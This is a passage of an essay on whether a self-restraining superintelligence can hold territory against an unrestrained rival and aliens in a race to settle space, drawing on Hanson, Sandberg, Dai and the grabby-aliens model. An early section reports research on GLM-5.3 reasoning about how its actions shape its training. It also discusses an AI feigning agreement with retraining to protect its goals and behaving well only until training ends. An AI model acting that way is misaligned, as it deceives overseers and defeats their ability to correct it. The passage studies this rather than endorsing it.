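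Good intentions may not be enough to preserve a shared resource. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) gave agents either an altruistic norm, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or a selfish one. With simple rule-following agents, altruistic populations lasted longer when the resource grew back slowly, and mixed populations usually did best when it was plentiful. With language models as agents and a slow-growing resource, populations built on several of the models collapsed early whichever norm they started with, because they failed to adapt. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups of agents in GovSim, an earlier test, also failed to preserve a renewable resource. Such failures probably matter less for a superintelligence, which could work out how much it was safe to take.

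### Models that reason about their own training

Developers today usually train a model, study it and build the next one, often reusing methods and data, rather than letting AI agents reproduce freely. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones, even though OpenAI writes its description of desired behaviour for only the next three months or so. If this is right, restraint could pass from one model to the next by default, along with any mistake in how developers first defined it.

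Training is itself a kind of selection, since it makes some behaviours more common and others rarer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a way to measure this selection in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by receiving rewards. The method divides the change in how often a trait appears among the training pressures that caused it. Such measurements might eventually let developers find out why restraint is weakening before it disappears.

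A model may also try to influence the selection. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasoned during standard tests that its answers might become training material. It considered that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, or asked itself what kind of agent it wanted to become. The tests didn't mention training or later models, and the researchers hadn't tried to produce this reasoning. Their best guess is that the reasoning grew out of the model's efforts during training to work out how to earn rewards.

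GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended and then pursue those goals. They found only occasional examples in one model, and reasoning about training is very different from controlling it. The evidence matters for superintelligence mainly because it suggests that AIs can start protecting their goals without anyone asking them to.

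This would make R's restraint more stable against accidents and hostile edits, but it could also make R harder to correct. If people decided R had misunderstood what they wanted and asked to retrain it, an AI determined to protect its goals might pretend to agree and carry on as before. A restrained AI can't do that, because it has promised not to deceive or overrule people. It can warn them that the change would weaken its restraint, but it has to let them make it.

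## Whether the race to settle space favours those who hold nothing back

Even if every copy of R stays restrained, U may get to the stars first. In the early 1980s the astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that races like this were no cause for worry, because aggressive civilizations would destroy themselves with their own weapons and the societies that lasted long enough to settle the galaxy would be the least inclined to conquer it. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson used economic theory instead of intuitions of this kind. He concluded that the frontier, the outer edge of the settled region, would eventually belong to whoever sacrificed everything else for speed, whatever the first settlers had wanted.

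### Hanson's model of the frontier

Hanson treats space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed, his name for a self-replicating probe (a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material at its destination), lands at an oasis and starts a colony. The colony grows and launches seeds of its own. Growth per generation is

G = R(T − x/v) / (C · A).

In this formula R is a quantity of resources, not the restrained AI. The symbols are:

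- **G** is the average number of a colony's seeds that reach the next oases.
- **x** is the distance each seed flies.
- **v** is its speed, so the flight takes x/v.
- **T** is the time from one generation's landing to the next. Subtracting the flight leaves T − x/v, the time a colony spends growing before it launches.
- **R(T − x/v)** is what the colony can spend on seeds after growing for that long, once it has paid for its launching equipment.
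- **C** is the cost of each seed, which depends on how fast and how tough it is.
- **A** is the number of seeds a colony must launch for one to survive the flight, on average.

A colony can send out R/C seeds, and one in every A of them arrives, so the number that arrive per colony is G = R/(AC). Each generation lands x light-years further out than the last and T years later, so the lineage advances at a speed of x/T. If G is below 1, the lineage shrinks and dies out. Under Hanson's rule, the frontier moves at the highest x/T for which G is at least 1.

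To see why, suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, so that G is 2. The colony could have launched earlier, when it could build only 500 seeds, and still expected one survivor. A colony that did this would pull ahead, and its descendants would become the new frontier. Whenever G is above 1, a colony can get ahead in this way by launching slightly sooner or aiming slightly further. The process stops only when G equals 1, which means that R/C equals A. At a stable frontier, then, an average of one seed from each oasis survives to start a new colony, even if a colony converts an entire star system into a trillion ships.

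Tougher seeds therefore greatly reduce the number that must be launched. If seeds face the same risk in every light-year, halving that risk cuts the number needed from a trillion to a million, and halving it again cuts it to a thousand. R is at a disadvantage if it insists on carrying people. If living passengers doubled a ship's risk of failure in each light-year, R would have to launch a trillion ships where U launched a million.

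Another of Hanson's results helps R. When the risk per light-year is constant, frontier colonies don't launch until their growth has begun to slow, because a colony that is still growing quickly gains more from the extra seeds it can build by waiting than it loses from the delay. Hanson infers that settlers who wanted to win the race wouldn't leave our solar system in earnest until economic growth here slowed. R's people might have until then to decide what they wanted.

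In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind the frontier inherit their ancestors' tendency to hurry, so they use whatever they have to catch up instead of settling down. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks, because resources that are slow to exploit don't help colonists in a race.

### What the model assumes

The argument needs four assumptions. Settlers' values must vary or be able to change. Colonies must be independent enough to act on their values. Property rights in unsettled systems must be unenforceable, so that each system goes to whoever lands first. And the race must last long enough for the fastest settlers to pull ahead. The first two hold if R and U are both in the race, even if neither changes. The third depends on whether anyone can enforce rules in places that light takes thousands of years to reach. The fourth is the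 most doubtful, and most of the later debate is about it.

Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson also assumed that no ship can reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage, that technology has stopped improving, and that conquering a developed oasis takes more resources than the oasis is worth. He gave the full scenario at least a 5% chance of applying well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years' time.

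Hanson also doesn't estimate how much of the universe the settlers would burn, and it could be very little. A wave moving at nearly the speed of light would cross the Milky Way in about 100,000 years. If the settlers used all the starlight the galaxy produced in that time, they would use about one part in 100,000 of what its stars give off in 10 billion years. They would burn much more only if they could quickly turn whole stars into fuel.

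### Keeping half of every system

An example with invented numbers that don't come from Hanson can illustrate how far R would fall behind if it kept something back at every stop. R and U both advance in hops of 100 light-years at half the speed of light, so each flight takes 200 years. R sets aside for people half of what each colony has gathered by the time it launches, and U sets aside nothing.

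One of R's colonies has to gather twice the resources to launch as many seeds as one of U's. If the colony is still doubling every year, this delays the launch by one year. A one-year delay in every 200 years slows R's frontier by about 0.5%. When U's frontier has advanced a billion light-years, R's is about 5 million light-years behind, roughly twice the distance to the Andromeda galaxy.

The delay is small because ships spend most of their time in flight. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes slower probes, which travel at 1% of the speed of light and stop for 1,000 years after every 100 light-years, yet the frontier still advances at ten-elevenths of their speed. But if frontier colonies wait until growth slows, as Hanson expects, R takes longer to gather the second half. If growth had fallen to a tenth of its early rate, the delay would be about ten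 years and R's frontier would advance nearly 5% more slowly.

Even 0.5% is serious in a long race. If R followed U along the same route, U would reach distant systems ten million years earlier and take them all. R's best hope is to hold the directions it started with. For example, R's ships might set out in 90% of directions and U's in the other 10%, and U might have to go around R's territory because R holds all the systems where U's ships would need to stop.

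U can still creep sideways. If U travels λ times as fast as R, then while R's frontier advances one light-year, U's ships along the border can cover λ light-years. They need one light-year of outward movement to keep level with R, and by Pythagoras's theorem that leaves √(λ² − 1) light-years of sideways movement into space that R hasn't reached. As the frontier grows from radius r₀ to radius r, the border swings through an angle of

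√(λ² − 1) × ln(r / r₀) radians.

If λ is 1.005, the border swings through about 92 degrees as the frontier grows from 100 light-years to a billion, and R's share of the frontier falls from 90% to about 18%. Keeping half of everything makes little difference over one hop, but over ten million hops it loses R most of the frontier.

### Settling first and using the resources later

R can avoid nearly all of this by changing when it keeps things back. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, made this point in a 2012 reply to Hanson. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could expand at nearly full speed until they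 reached the most distant galaxies and only then start using what they had claimed.

Their ships would have to carry instructions to eventually stop and do something else, but these would barely slow the ships down. A self-replicating probe already needs a huge store of software, star maps and engineering knowledge. Shulman supposed that the extra instructions might increase that store by one part in a billion. Because the store would be a small part of the ship, the ship might travel slower by one part in a trillion. While the Locusts travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind, far less than the differences that chance would produce. With a handicap this small, R would lose less than a thousandth of a percentage point of the frontier to U.

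In an endless universe, any handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians. If the Eudaimonians were slower by one part in a trillion, they would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and they would have been surrounded long before then. But cosmic expansion limits the race to some billions of light-years, which is too short for selection to eliminate a civilization with so small a handicap.

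Shulman's plan suits R particularly well because the ships' instructions needn't specify how the galaxies will be used. He suggested that a ship might carry an order to obey later messages from home, which would give people time to decide. By Ord's figures, if they deliberated for a million years after the ships left, only about one galaxy in 5,000 would be too far away by then for their message ever to reach it.

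Hanson largely agreed in a comment. He accepted that a group controlling much of the initial frontier could end up with much of whatever remained unburned. But the group would first have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis only once that oasis was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. This would take a lot of foresight and self-control, and a human dynasty would probably fail. A machine has a better chance, since error correction can preserve its original instructions almost perfectly, though redesign and learning could still change how it understands them.

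Hanson's 2008 chapter gives another reason for optimism. A lineage can stay competitive while leaving a few colonists behind. After the main fleet leaves a distant oasis, the colony there may have some equipment left, and its owners can drop out of the race and develop the oasis. Selection works against this, but only weakly. In the example above, if R kept 1% of each colony's resources for later residents, it would delay each launch by about five days and slow its frontier by less than 0.01%.

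Hanson points out that these few stragglers determine what the settled region becomes, since they can hold their oases against later arrivals and spread to deserted ones nearby. Suppose 1,000 colonies passed through a region, 100 of them R's and 900 U's. If R's colonies always left someone behind and U's did so one time in a hundred, R would have 100 settled oases and U would have 9, giving R about 92% of them. If U were a pure locust, which never leaves anyone behind, R would have them all.

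### Longer jumps

Selection also needs generations, and there may be very few. If ships stopped every 100 light-years to build more ships, a journey of a billion light-years would take ten million generations. But Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) argue in *Eternity in six hours* that ships needn't make these stops. There is little to stop for between galaxies, so reaching the furthest one is much like reaching the nearest, but takes longer. One civilization could launch probes directly at every galaxy within reach, and each probe that arrives could then launch others at every star in its galaxy.

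The plan relies on a 30-gram replicator and a much heavier rocket to slow it down on arrival. A Dyson swarm supplies the energy to launch the fleet.

| Launch speed | Rocket used for braking | Galaxies reached | Time to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

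The times include spare probes, two for each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest. If replicators had to weigh 500 tonnes, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,000 years, which is still very short on this timescale.

Armstrong and Sandberg use this plan to answer Hanson. His model assumes that probes travel in short hops, so there are many generations in which values could drift towards pure expansion. With long jumps, two or three generations are enough to reach nearly every star. If one probe in a million were unrestrained, and its kind left twice as many successors as the others in each generation, they would make up only about eight in a million after three generations. Direct flight would also remove much of the reason to use up resources on the way.

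The plan is most vulnerable to dust. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits an unshielded probe with the energy of an exploding grenade. The number of probes needed for one to arrive grows exponentially with the density of the dust. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the longest flights would need about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dangerous dust, they would need about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg accept that journeys beyond our local group of galaxies would then become difficult. Slower or better-shielded ships might still get through. If they didn't, settlers would have to stop often to replace their losses, and Hanson's model would apply again.

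Cosmic expansion is another reason to stop sometimes, because it gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies around it. In *Space races* (2018), Sandberg reports that a ship launched at half the speed of light gets 86% further if it stops every billion years to speed up again. This would increase the reachable volume more than sixfold, so a competitive civilization would probably make these stops. But one stop every billion years allows only a handful of generations, far too few for the kind of selection Hanson describes.

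### What speed costs

With few generations, U can still win by launching faster ships, and the question becomes how much R would have to spend to match them. Sandberg works this out for a civilization that can convert mass perfectly into energy. If it makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them, their speed is

v = c√(1 − f²),

where c is the speed of light. Using 90% of its resources as fuel gives a speed of 99.5% of c, and using 99% gives 99.995%. So burning most of what was left makes the ships only half a percent faster, and there are a tenth as many of them. Real engines would do worse. Dust and radiation also limit how fast a ship can safely go, however much energy is available.

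Sandberg calculates that the mass of one solar system, converted entirely to energy, could send about 5,400 tonnes of probes at 96% of light speed to every star in the reachable universe. He concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with the space they opened up. In that case, R could match U's ships without giving up much that people wanted.

But tiny differences in speed still decide who arrives first. Over a billion light-years, a ship that is faster by one part in a billion arrives about a year earlier. If whoever arrives first owns the galaxy, as Sandberg assumes, then R should win because it is larger. It could send as many probes as U to the same places and use its remaining resources to make them faster, so it would reach every galaxy first. U could focus its resources on sending faster ships to a few targets, but R could do the same if it knew which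 ones. U would therefore gain by launching secretly.

R's advantage disappears once both sides reach the highest safe speed. U's 10% is enough for a full set of probes, and R can't use its 90% to go any faster. If U launches a year before R, it arrives a year earlier almost everywhere. By waiting a year for permission, R would lose one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe if it were alone, but could lose nearly all of it to a rival this well prepared.

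R has some time before that point. Sandberg shows that launching early is a mistake while technology is improving quickly, because a later, faster ship overtakes the first. Over a billion light-years, a ship travelling at 99% of light speed would overtake one travelling at 98%, even if it left ten million years later. R's people should therefore settle the question and give permission while ships are still improving, before the best possible ship is ready.

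Leaving nearby stars unsettled may set R back more than leaving distant ones. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first of two groups uses 80% of a solar system's resources to send a ship to a destination 200 light-years away, and it arrives after 240 years. The second group has fewer resources and would need 361 years to fly there directly, but it first settles nearby stars, pools their resources for one fast launch, and arrives after 214 years. The first group could have claimed those stars itself, and Sandberg calls its failure to do so a major strategic mistake. R might make the same mistake if people asked it to leave the nearest few hundred stars alone. It could reserve the Earth, and perhaps the solar system once it had bases elsewhere, but it would need some of the neighbouring stars early on.

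### Whether the race would burn everything

Wei Dai is less convinced that settlers would burn so little. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, he argues that strategy-stealing needs a fixed prize, whereas the race for space looks more like a tragedy of the commons, in which competitors destroy part of what they are competing for. Each side can get a larger share of what remains by burning more of its resources.

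Dai illustrates this with two players who each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each player burns an amount c of what it owns, and the players divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. Player A therefore ends up with

(0.5 − c_A) + c_A / (c_A + c_B).

If both players do the best they can, each burns 0.25 of a galaxy, half of its original property. They split the second galaxy equally, as they would have if neither had burned anything, and each finishes with 0.75 instead of 1.

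Suppose R and U replace Dai's players, with R starting with 0.9 of the first galaxy and U with 0.1. U's best move is to burn everything it has, and R's best reply is to burn about 0.22, which wins it 68% of the second galaxy. R wastes a lot and ends up with 81% of what is left, down from 90%. It isn't outcompeted in this round, but many such rounds would be more dangerous.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that the race would work like this. His best guess is that a tiny fraction of resources is enough to send an enormous number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so burning more wouldn't help. Dai answers that a side could burn resources on extra colony ships and warships instead of speed. He adds that if ships can't fly directly across the universe, and settlers can harvest a star quickly, every colony along the way will have new targets worth burning its star for. They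 disagree mostly about physics. Dai's formula assumes that twice the effort always wins twice as much relative to the other side, which seems unlikely once one ship has landed and begun to build. The assumption is more plausible if several ships arrive together and have to fight.

Sandberg finds two situations in which using large amounts of resources on extra probes makes sense. In the first, the route is so dangerous that only a vast number of probes can get one through. In the second, both sides in a race have reached the speed limit, and each extra probe adds a chance of winning if the rival's ship fails. He also warns that early waste could matter more than it seems, because resources may be far more valuable in the distant future, when a colder universe makes computing more efficient. He puts the possible loss from using them too soon at a factor of 10³⁰.

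Dai uses a game to make a separate point about caution. Either player can press a button that gives the presser a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining both. The cautious player values its own victory at 3, the other's at 2 and ruin at 0. The reckless player values only its own victory. If the cautious player waits, the reckless one will press, which is worth 1.2 to the cautious player. Pressing first is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so the cautious player surrenders at once. R could lose a race in this way, without a war, if it cared more than U about what a war would destroy.

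### Locusts

If U wanted galaxies to make paperclips, it might agree with R not to burn them, but a locust would have no reason to agree. Carlsmith imagines a locust burning an entire galaxy to travel 1% faster.

Shulman doubted that many people would want to pay for a fleet of locusts, since launching one takes a huge effort and the project wouldn't excite people. Greenblatt also thinks strongly locust-like values are fairly unlikely. But Hanson's argument doesn't depend on anyone choosing such values if selection can produce them. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) similarly predicts that a civilization whose probes had different and competing goals would, as a whole, expand very aggressively.

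Whether R should burn galaxies too depends on how many are still ahead. If burning one galaxy made all of R's later ships 1% faster, they would get 1% further in every direction and reach about 3% more galaxies. With billions still to reach, R would gain millions of galaxies by burning one. But if R had to burn every galaxy to keep up the extra 1%, it would reach 3% more galaxies and have none left. Against a rival, burning a galaxy is worthwhile if it wins R more than one galaxy that it would otherwise have lost, which is most likely early on. Shulman noted that there is no reason to burn the last galaxies, because there are no more to reach from them.

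R can therefore burn galaxies as U does for a while and then stop. Suppose that burning galaxies gives a 1% gain in speed, and that R burns as many as U for the first quarter of the distance and none after that. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, the first quarter contains less than 2% of the galaxies. U is then 1% faster for the remaining three-quarters. By the formula for the border, the border moves about 11 degrees into R's side, and R's share of the frontier falls from 90% to about 83%, but R has kept nearly all the galaxies it reached, while U has burned its own.

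This estimate depends on the gain being as small as 1%. If burning made U 10% faster, the same plan would leave R with about 64% of the frontier. Sandberg's equation suggests that a gain that large is impossible for ships already travelling at 95% of light speed or more, but slower ships could achieve it. R would also have to burn galaxies that people might have wanted, and it should get their permission before the race begins.

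### Which restraints survive the race

R loses almost nothing by delaying its use of the systems it claims, as long as its ships expand as fast as U's and hold each system until people decide what to do with it. It can also spare the Earth and leave a small part of each colony's resources for later inhabitants. Keeping back half of everything before each launch is safe over a journey of two or three jumps but ruinous over one of ten million.

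Requiring consent works only if people give general permission in advance. A colony a million light-years away that asked for instructions would wait two million years for a reply, and U's ships would have moved on long before it arrived. People would have to approve a plan that nobody could revoke and trust R's distant copies to hold the galaxies for them. That is weaker control than running their own affairs, though they could keep full control of the Earth and the final say over most of the rest.

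If R kept to the solar system, U could take every other star within reach, and R's share would fall to about one part in 10²¹. R could still expand later and settle what U had passed over. Hanson allows for slower waves of colonists who use the resources that the first wave ignored, and a second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would cover about half the volume that the first did. But R would find very little to settle if U had left colonists to develop each system.

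## Meeting alien civilizations that expand without limit

Even if R kept its share of the frontier against U, it might eventually reach galaxies that another civilization already held. Sagan and Newman expected such a civilization to be peaceful. They argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations destroy themselves. They also argued that the survivors would mostly stay at home, because advanced societies would stop growing in population and feel little pressure to find new territory. The scientist and novelist David Brin reports in *Xenology* that the galaxy would then fill very slowly, and that it was just possible the nearest expanding civilization hadn't reached us yet.

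Centauri Dreams' *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel* (2017) quotes another of their arguments. People who could live indefinitely would have a lot to lose on a dangerous voyage, and natural selection would favour those who most wanted to keep living. The result would be a civilization with "a profound commitment to stasis".

Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the limits of growth would select for restraint. He thought it unrealistic to ship resources between stars, so a civilization could last a million years or more only if it almost entirely stopped increasing its use of matter and energy. Arithmetic supports this for a civilization with one star. An economy that started with humanity's energy use and took a million years to reach the Sun's whole output would grow by only 0.003% a year on average. But self-replicating probes build with local material, so a civilization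 could use them to expand to other stars without shipping resources between them.

### Whether one exception is enough

These arguments describe what most civilizations would do, but a single exception might fill a galaxy. At a tenth of the speed of light, probes could cross the Milky Way in about a million years, not counting stops. Suppose a thousand civilizations have arisen there, each with a 99% chance of staying home. The chance that all stayed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Each would need a 99.93% chance of staying to give even odds that none left.

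This calculation treats the civilizations as independent, but Sagan and Newman suggested that they might not be, since some might build probes that hunt down other probes. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) cites later work that found hunters wouldn't reduce the number of probes much. Sagan and Newman also suggested that expanding civilizations may have deliberately bypassed our solar system because intelligence was evolving here. That would require the same policy across a whole galaxy, and critics use the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that need everyone to make the same choice.

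Kipping tests the objection on the scale of the universe. In his model, a small fraction of galaxies produce self-replicating waves at random times. Each wave spreads at a constant speed and leaves the galaxies it reaches unfit for new observers. The share of the universe that the waves have covered by now is

f = 1 − e^(−kλ),

where λ is the rate at which a galaxy produces such waves, and k depends on their speed, the time allowed and cosmic expansion. If the waves travel at a tenth of light speed and can start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they cover half the universe even if only one galaxy in a million has ever produced one. If none can start until 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, it takes one galaxy in 240,000. At close to light speed, one in a billion is enough. By the same formula, ten times as many waves would cover 99.9% of the universe.

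One exception is therefore more than enough to fill a galaxy if its probes work and don't stop. Kipping deliberately leaves out waves that stall or change their behaviour, so the figures may overstate how easily real probes would spread.

The emptiness of our galaxy is weak evidence that civilizations restrain themselves, because civilizations may be very rare, or too young or too far away for us to notice. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model the rates at which life arises, advances and dies out. They find that if Earth's timeline is typical, we shouldn't expect to have made contact.

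### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far away the exceptions are and when we might meet them. It calls a civilization "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. The paper also assumes that civilizations like ours don't arise inside a grabby civilization's territory. A grabby civilization needn't be cruel or wasteful, so R would be grabby too if it settled galaxies and built visible structures in them.

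The model is meant to explain why humans appeared so early. Suppose intelligent life requires n "hard steps", each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Some small stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, most advanced life should arise there, far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it should appear after today unless n is below 3 and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a civilization can arise in empty space only if it arises early.

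The model has three parameters:

- **The number of hard steps.** If Earth has passed e hard steps in a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, each step, and the time left over at the end, should take about 5.4 / (e + 1) billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which gives 12.5 steps. Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left for complex life, which gives 3.9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle estimate for n and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.
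- **The birth rate.** They assume that humanity might produce a grabby civilization within ten million years, and that our date is typical of those that do. This fixes the rate to within roughly a factor of two. It works even if humans never expand, just as you could estimate a planet's gravity from how high you could jump, without jumping.
- **The expansion speed.** When a typical grabby civilization arises, others already control a third to a half of the universe. If they spread slowly, we would probably see their territories, most of them looking much larger than the full Moon. If they spread at nearly the speed of light, they would arrive soon after their light did, and few observers would have time to see them coming. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues conclude that they spread at more than half the speed of light.

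An earlier model, *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, took a similar approach but needed a more detailed account of when civilizations arise.

With these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The civilizations' starting points are roughly 370 million to 2.5 billion light-years apart, given the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues assume. If our descendants expand, they could meet another civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years. R's territory would then stop growing at or below about 0.15% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable.

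The time until the meeting doesn't depend on how fast civilizations expand. If they all expanded half as fast, more of them would have room to arise, they would be half as far apart, and each would end up with an eighth as many galaxies. The estimate of speed may be wrong. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could expand without producing the signs astronomers have looked for. If so, we might have slower, closer neighbours that we haven't noticed. R would meet them at about the same time, but it would have less space.

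The model also implies that quiet civilizations are rare, unless almost no civilizations ever become grabby. With n at 6, we should expect even one other quiet civilization to have existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every grabby one. If each lasts a million years, the ratio would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one there now. Sagan and Newman's peaceful societies might last much longer, which would lower the ten million figure but not the 10,000.

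Hanson and colleagues consider such ratios bad news for humanity because we would have less than one chance in 10,000 of becoming grabby, and extinction is one of the main reasons a civilization might never do so. But a civilization that chose to stay at home would also count as quiet, so a high ratio could result from either widespread extinction or restraint.

### Later estimates

Much of the disagreement about the model concerns what we can infer from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were random members of some group of observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories on which more observers like us exist.

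In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, Tristan Cook tests both assumptions in a model with eight parameters. Under self-indication, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is less than 0.1%. Under self-sampling, which Cook thinks Hanson's group implicitly used, the chance is 64% to 92%, depending on how hard he assumes it is for life to arise. He therefore couldn't reproduce their conclusion.

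Cook also objects that Hanson's group changed the comparison partway through. They inferred many hard steps by comparing Earth with planets that stay habitable for about as long, then concluded that humanity is surprisingly early by comparing it with all advanced life, including life on planets that last far longer. We aren't especially early compared with life on planets like Earth, and if long-lived planets are habitable, our position among all advanced life favours few hard steps. Much depends on whether planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can support advanced life. If they certainly can, self-sampling also makes grabby neighbours likely.

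The hard steps are also disputed. Kipping cites a 2025 challenge by Mills and colleagues and builds his own model without hard steps. If there are none, humans look less early, and we have less reason to suppose that grabby aliens set a deadline.

Kipping gives another possible reason to expect neighbours. If observers like us arise at a rate proportional to λ, the number who still live outside anyone's territory is proportional to λe^(−kλ). This number is largest when kλ = 1, when expanding waves have covered about 63% of the universe. Self-indication favours such a universe, though Kipping offers this only as a rough argument.

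Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) also uses self-indication, and estimates how much space a civilization from Earth would get. With probes travelling at 80% of light speed, it would on average be the first to reach only 5% of the universe within its range, or 0.5% at Finnveden's median estimate of how common expanding civilizations are. If nobody left Earth, others would eventually settle about 64% (roughly 50% to 80% under other assumptions) of the space Earth could have claimed, and the rest would stay empty.

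Self-indication also implies that few civilizations like ours become grabby. When fewer civilizations expand, more observers like us can arise before one of them takes their galaxy. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), S. Jay Olson and Toby Ord find that, for each fraction of civilizations that might become grabby, we should divide its prior probability by the fraction. If we had thought 1% and 100% equally likely, we should now think 1% a hundred times as likely.

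The chance that R has neighbours somewhere in the observable universe could be 8% under some assumptions and more than 99.9% under others. R probably couldn't find out whether it has neighbours by waiting for a signal. In one of Cook's likelier scenarios, with about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a region the size of the observable universe, the chance that light from one reaches us in the next century is about one in 20 million.

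### Which aliens R would meet

Even if most civilizations are restrained, the ones R meets will be those that expand. Suppose that out of every thousand civilizations, 999 stay in their home systems and one settles a million galaxies. The 999 would hold 999 stars between them, while the expander would hold about 10¹⁴, assuming an average of 100 million stars per galaxy. R would almost certainly meet the expander first, because it occupies nearly all the places where R might meet somebody. This selection doesn't require the aliens to fight or reproduce.

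Selection can also operate within a species. Scientific American's *Galactic Extremism* suggests that unusually ruthless or zealous groups, rather than typical members, might drive expansion. If a planet had a thousand peaceful nations and one fanatical nation, and only the fanatical nation launched starships, all of the planet's starships would belong to fanatics.

Self-destruction might not remove aggressive civilizations either. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an AI could destroy the civilization that built it and then expand on its own. Sagan and Newman may have been right that reckless societies don't last, but R could still meet the machines those societies left behind.

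However, a civilization can expand quickly and still be restrained. An alien version of R that spared its home world and settled everything else at full speed would hold about as much space as a locust. A civilization that expands 10% faster reaches a third more space, so R should expect fast neighbours, but it can't infer much else about them. Neighbours that came in a few long jumps may have kept their founders' values, but Hanson's 1998 model suggests that after millions of short hops, those at the frontier would care about little besides speed.

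### What R loses by starting late

Suppose that R and an alien civilization start a distance D apart and expand towards each other at the same speed v, but R starts τ years later. After t years, the aliens' front has covered vt and R's has covered v(t − τ). They meet when these add up to D, which puts the border at a distance from R of

(D − vτ) / 2.

Without the delay, the border would have been D/2 from R, so waiting moves it towards R by vτ/2. If the two civilizations start a billion light-years apart and expand at half the speed of light, R loses 250 light-years by waiting a thousand years, out of the 500 million it would have held in that direction. With similar neighbours on every side, R would lose about 1.5 millionths of its territory.

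A slower front would lose R far more territory than a short delay. If R's front is 1% slower, it covers only 0.99/1.99 of the distance before the two meet, so the border is about 2.5 million light-years closer to R. R would have to start ten million years late to lose that much by waiting. Keeping back half of every colony's resources before launch, which slowed R's front by about 0.5% in the earlier example, would move the border about 1.25 million light-years closer to R.

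Neither loss is large compared with the effect of luck. If the aliens happened to start 500 million years before R, the border would be 125 million light-years closer to R.

These figures ignore cosmic expansion, which carries the two civilizations apart and may prevent distant ones from ever meeting. It also puts galaxies out of reach while R waits, but by Ord's figures R would lose only about 0.2 millionths of them by waiting a thousand years. With neighbours a billion light-years away on every side, R would therefore lose about eight times as much by waiting as it would without them, but the loss would still be tiny.

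Waiting is much less dangerous when the rivals are aliens than when the rival is an unrestrained superintelligence that starts from the same place and heads for the same targets. Aliens start so far away that the restrained superintelligence would reach most of the galaxies on its own side first, even after a long delay.

Aliens are also less likely than U to surround R. A slightly faster U can gradually surround R's territory because the two set out together. Aliens who started a billion light-years away and expanded 1% faster than R would have to reach a point at least 100 billion light-years beyond R to surround it, far outside the reachable universe.

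### Three policies

R's people could ask it to stay in the solar system, to expand while keeping a reserve for humans, or to expand while leaving room for alien life as well.

| Policy | Territory when R meets aliens | Effect on alien life |
|---|---|---|
| Never leave the solar system | One star | R leaves it alone, but other expanders may not |
| Expand at full speed, with a reserve for humans | 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, on Hanson's estimates | R's settlements may prevent it from arising |
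| Expand at full speed, with room for alien life too | About the same | It can arise inside R's territory |

Staying at home works for a self-restraining superintelligence only if its unrestrained rival and any people who want to leave stay too. If it let those people go, they would become the expanding civilization instead, but stopping them would mean overruling the humans its restraint is meant to serve.

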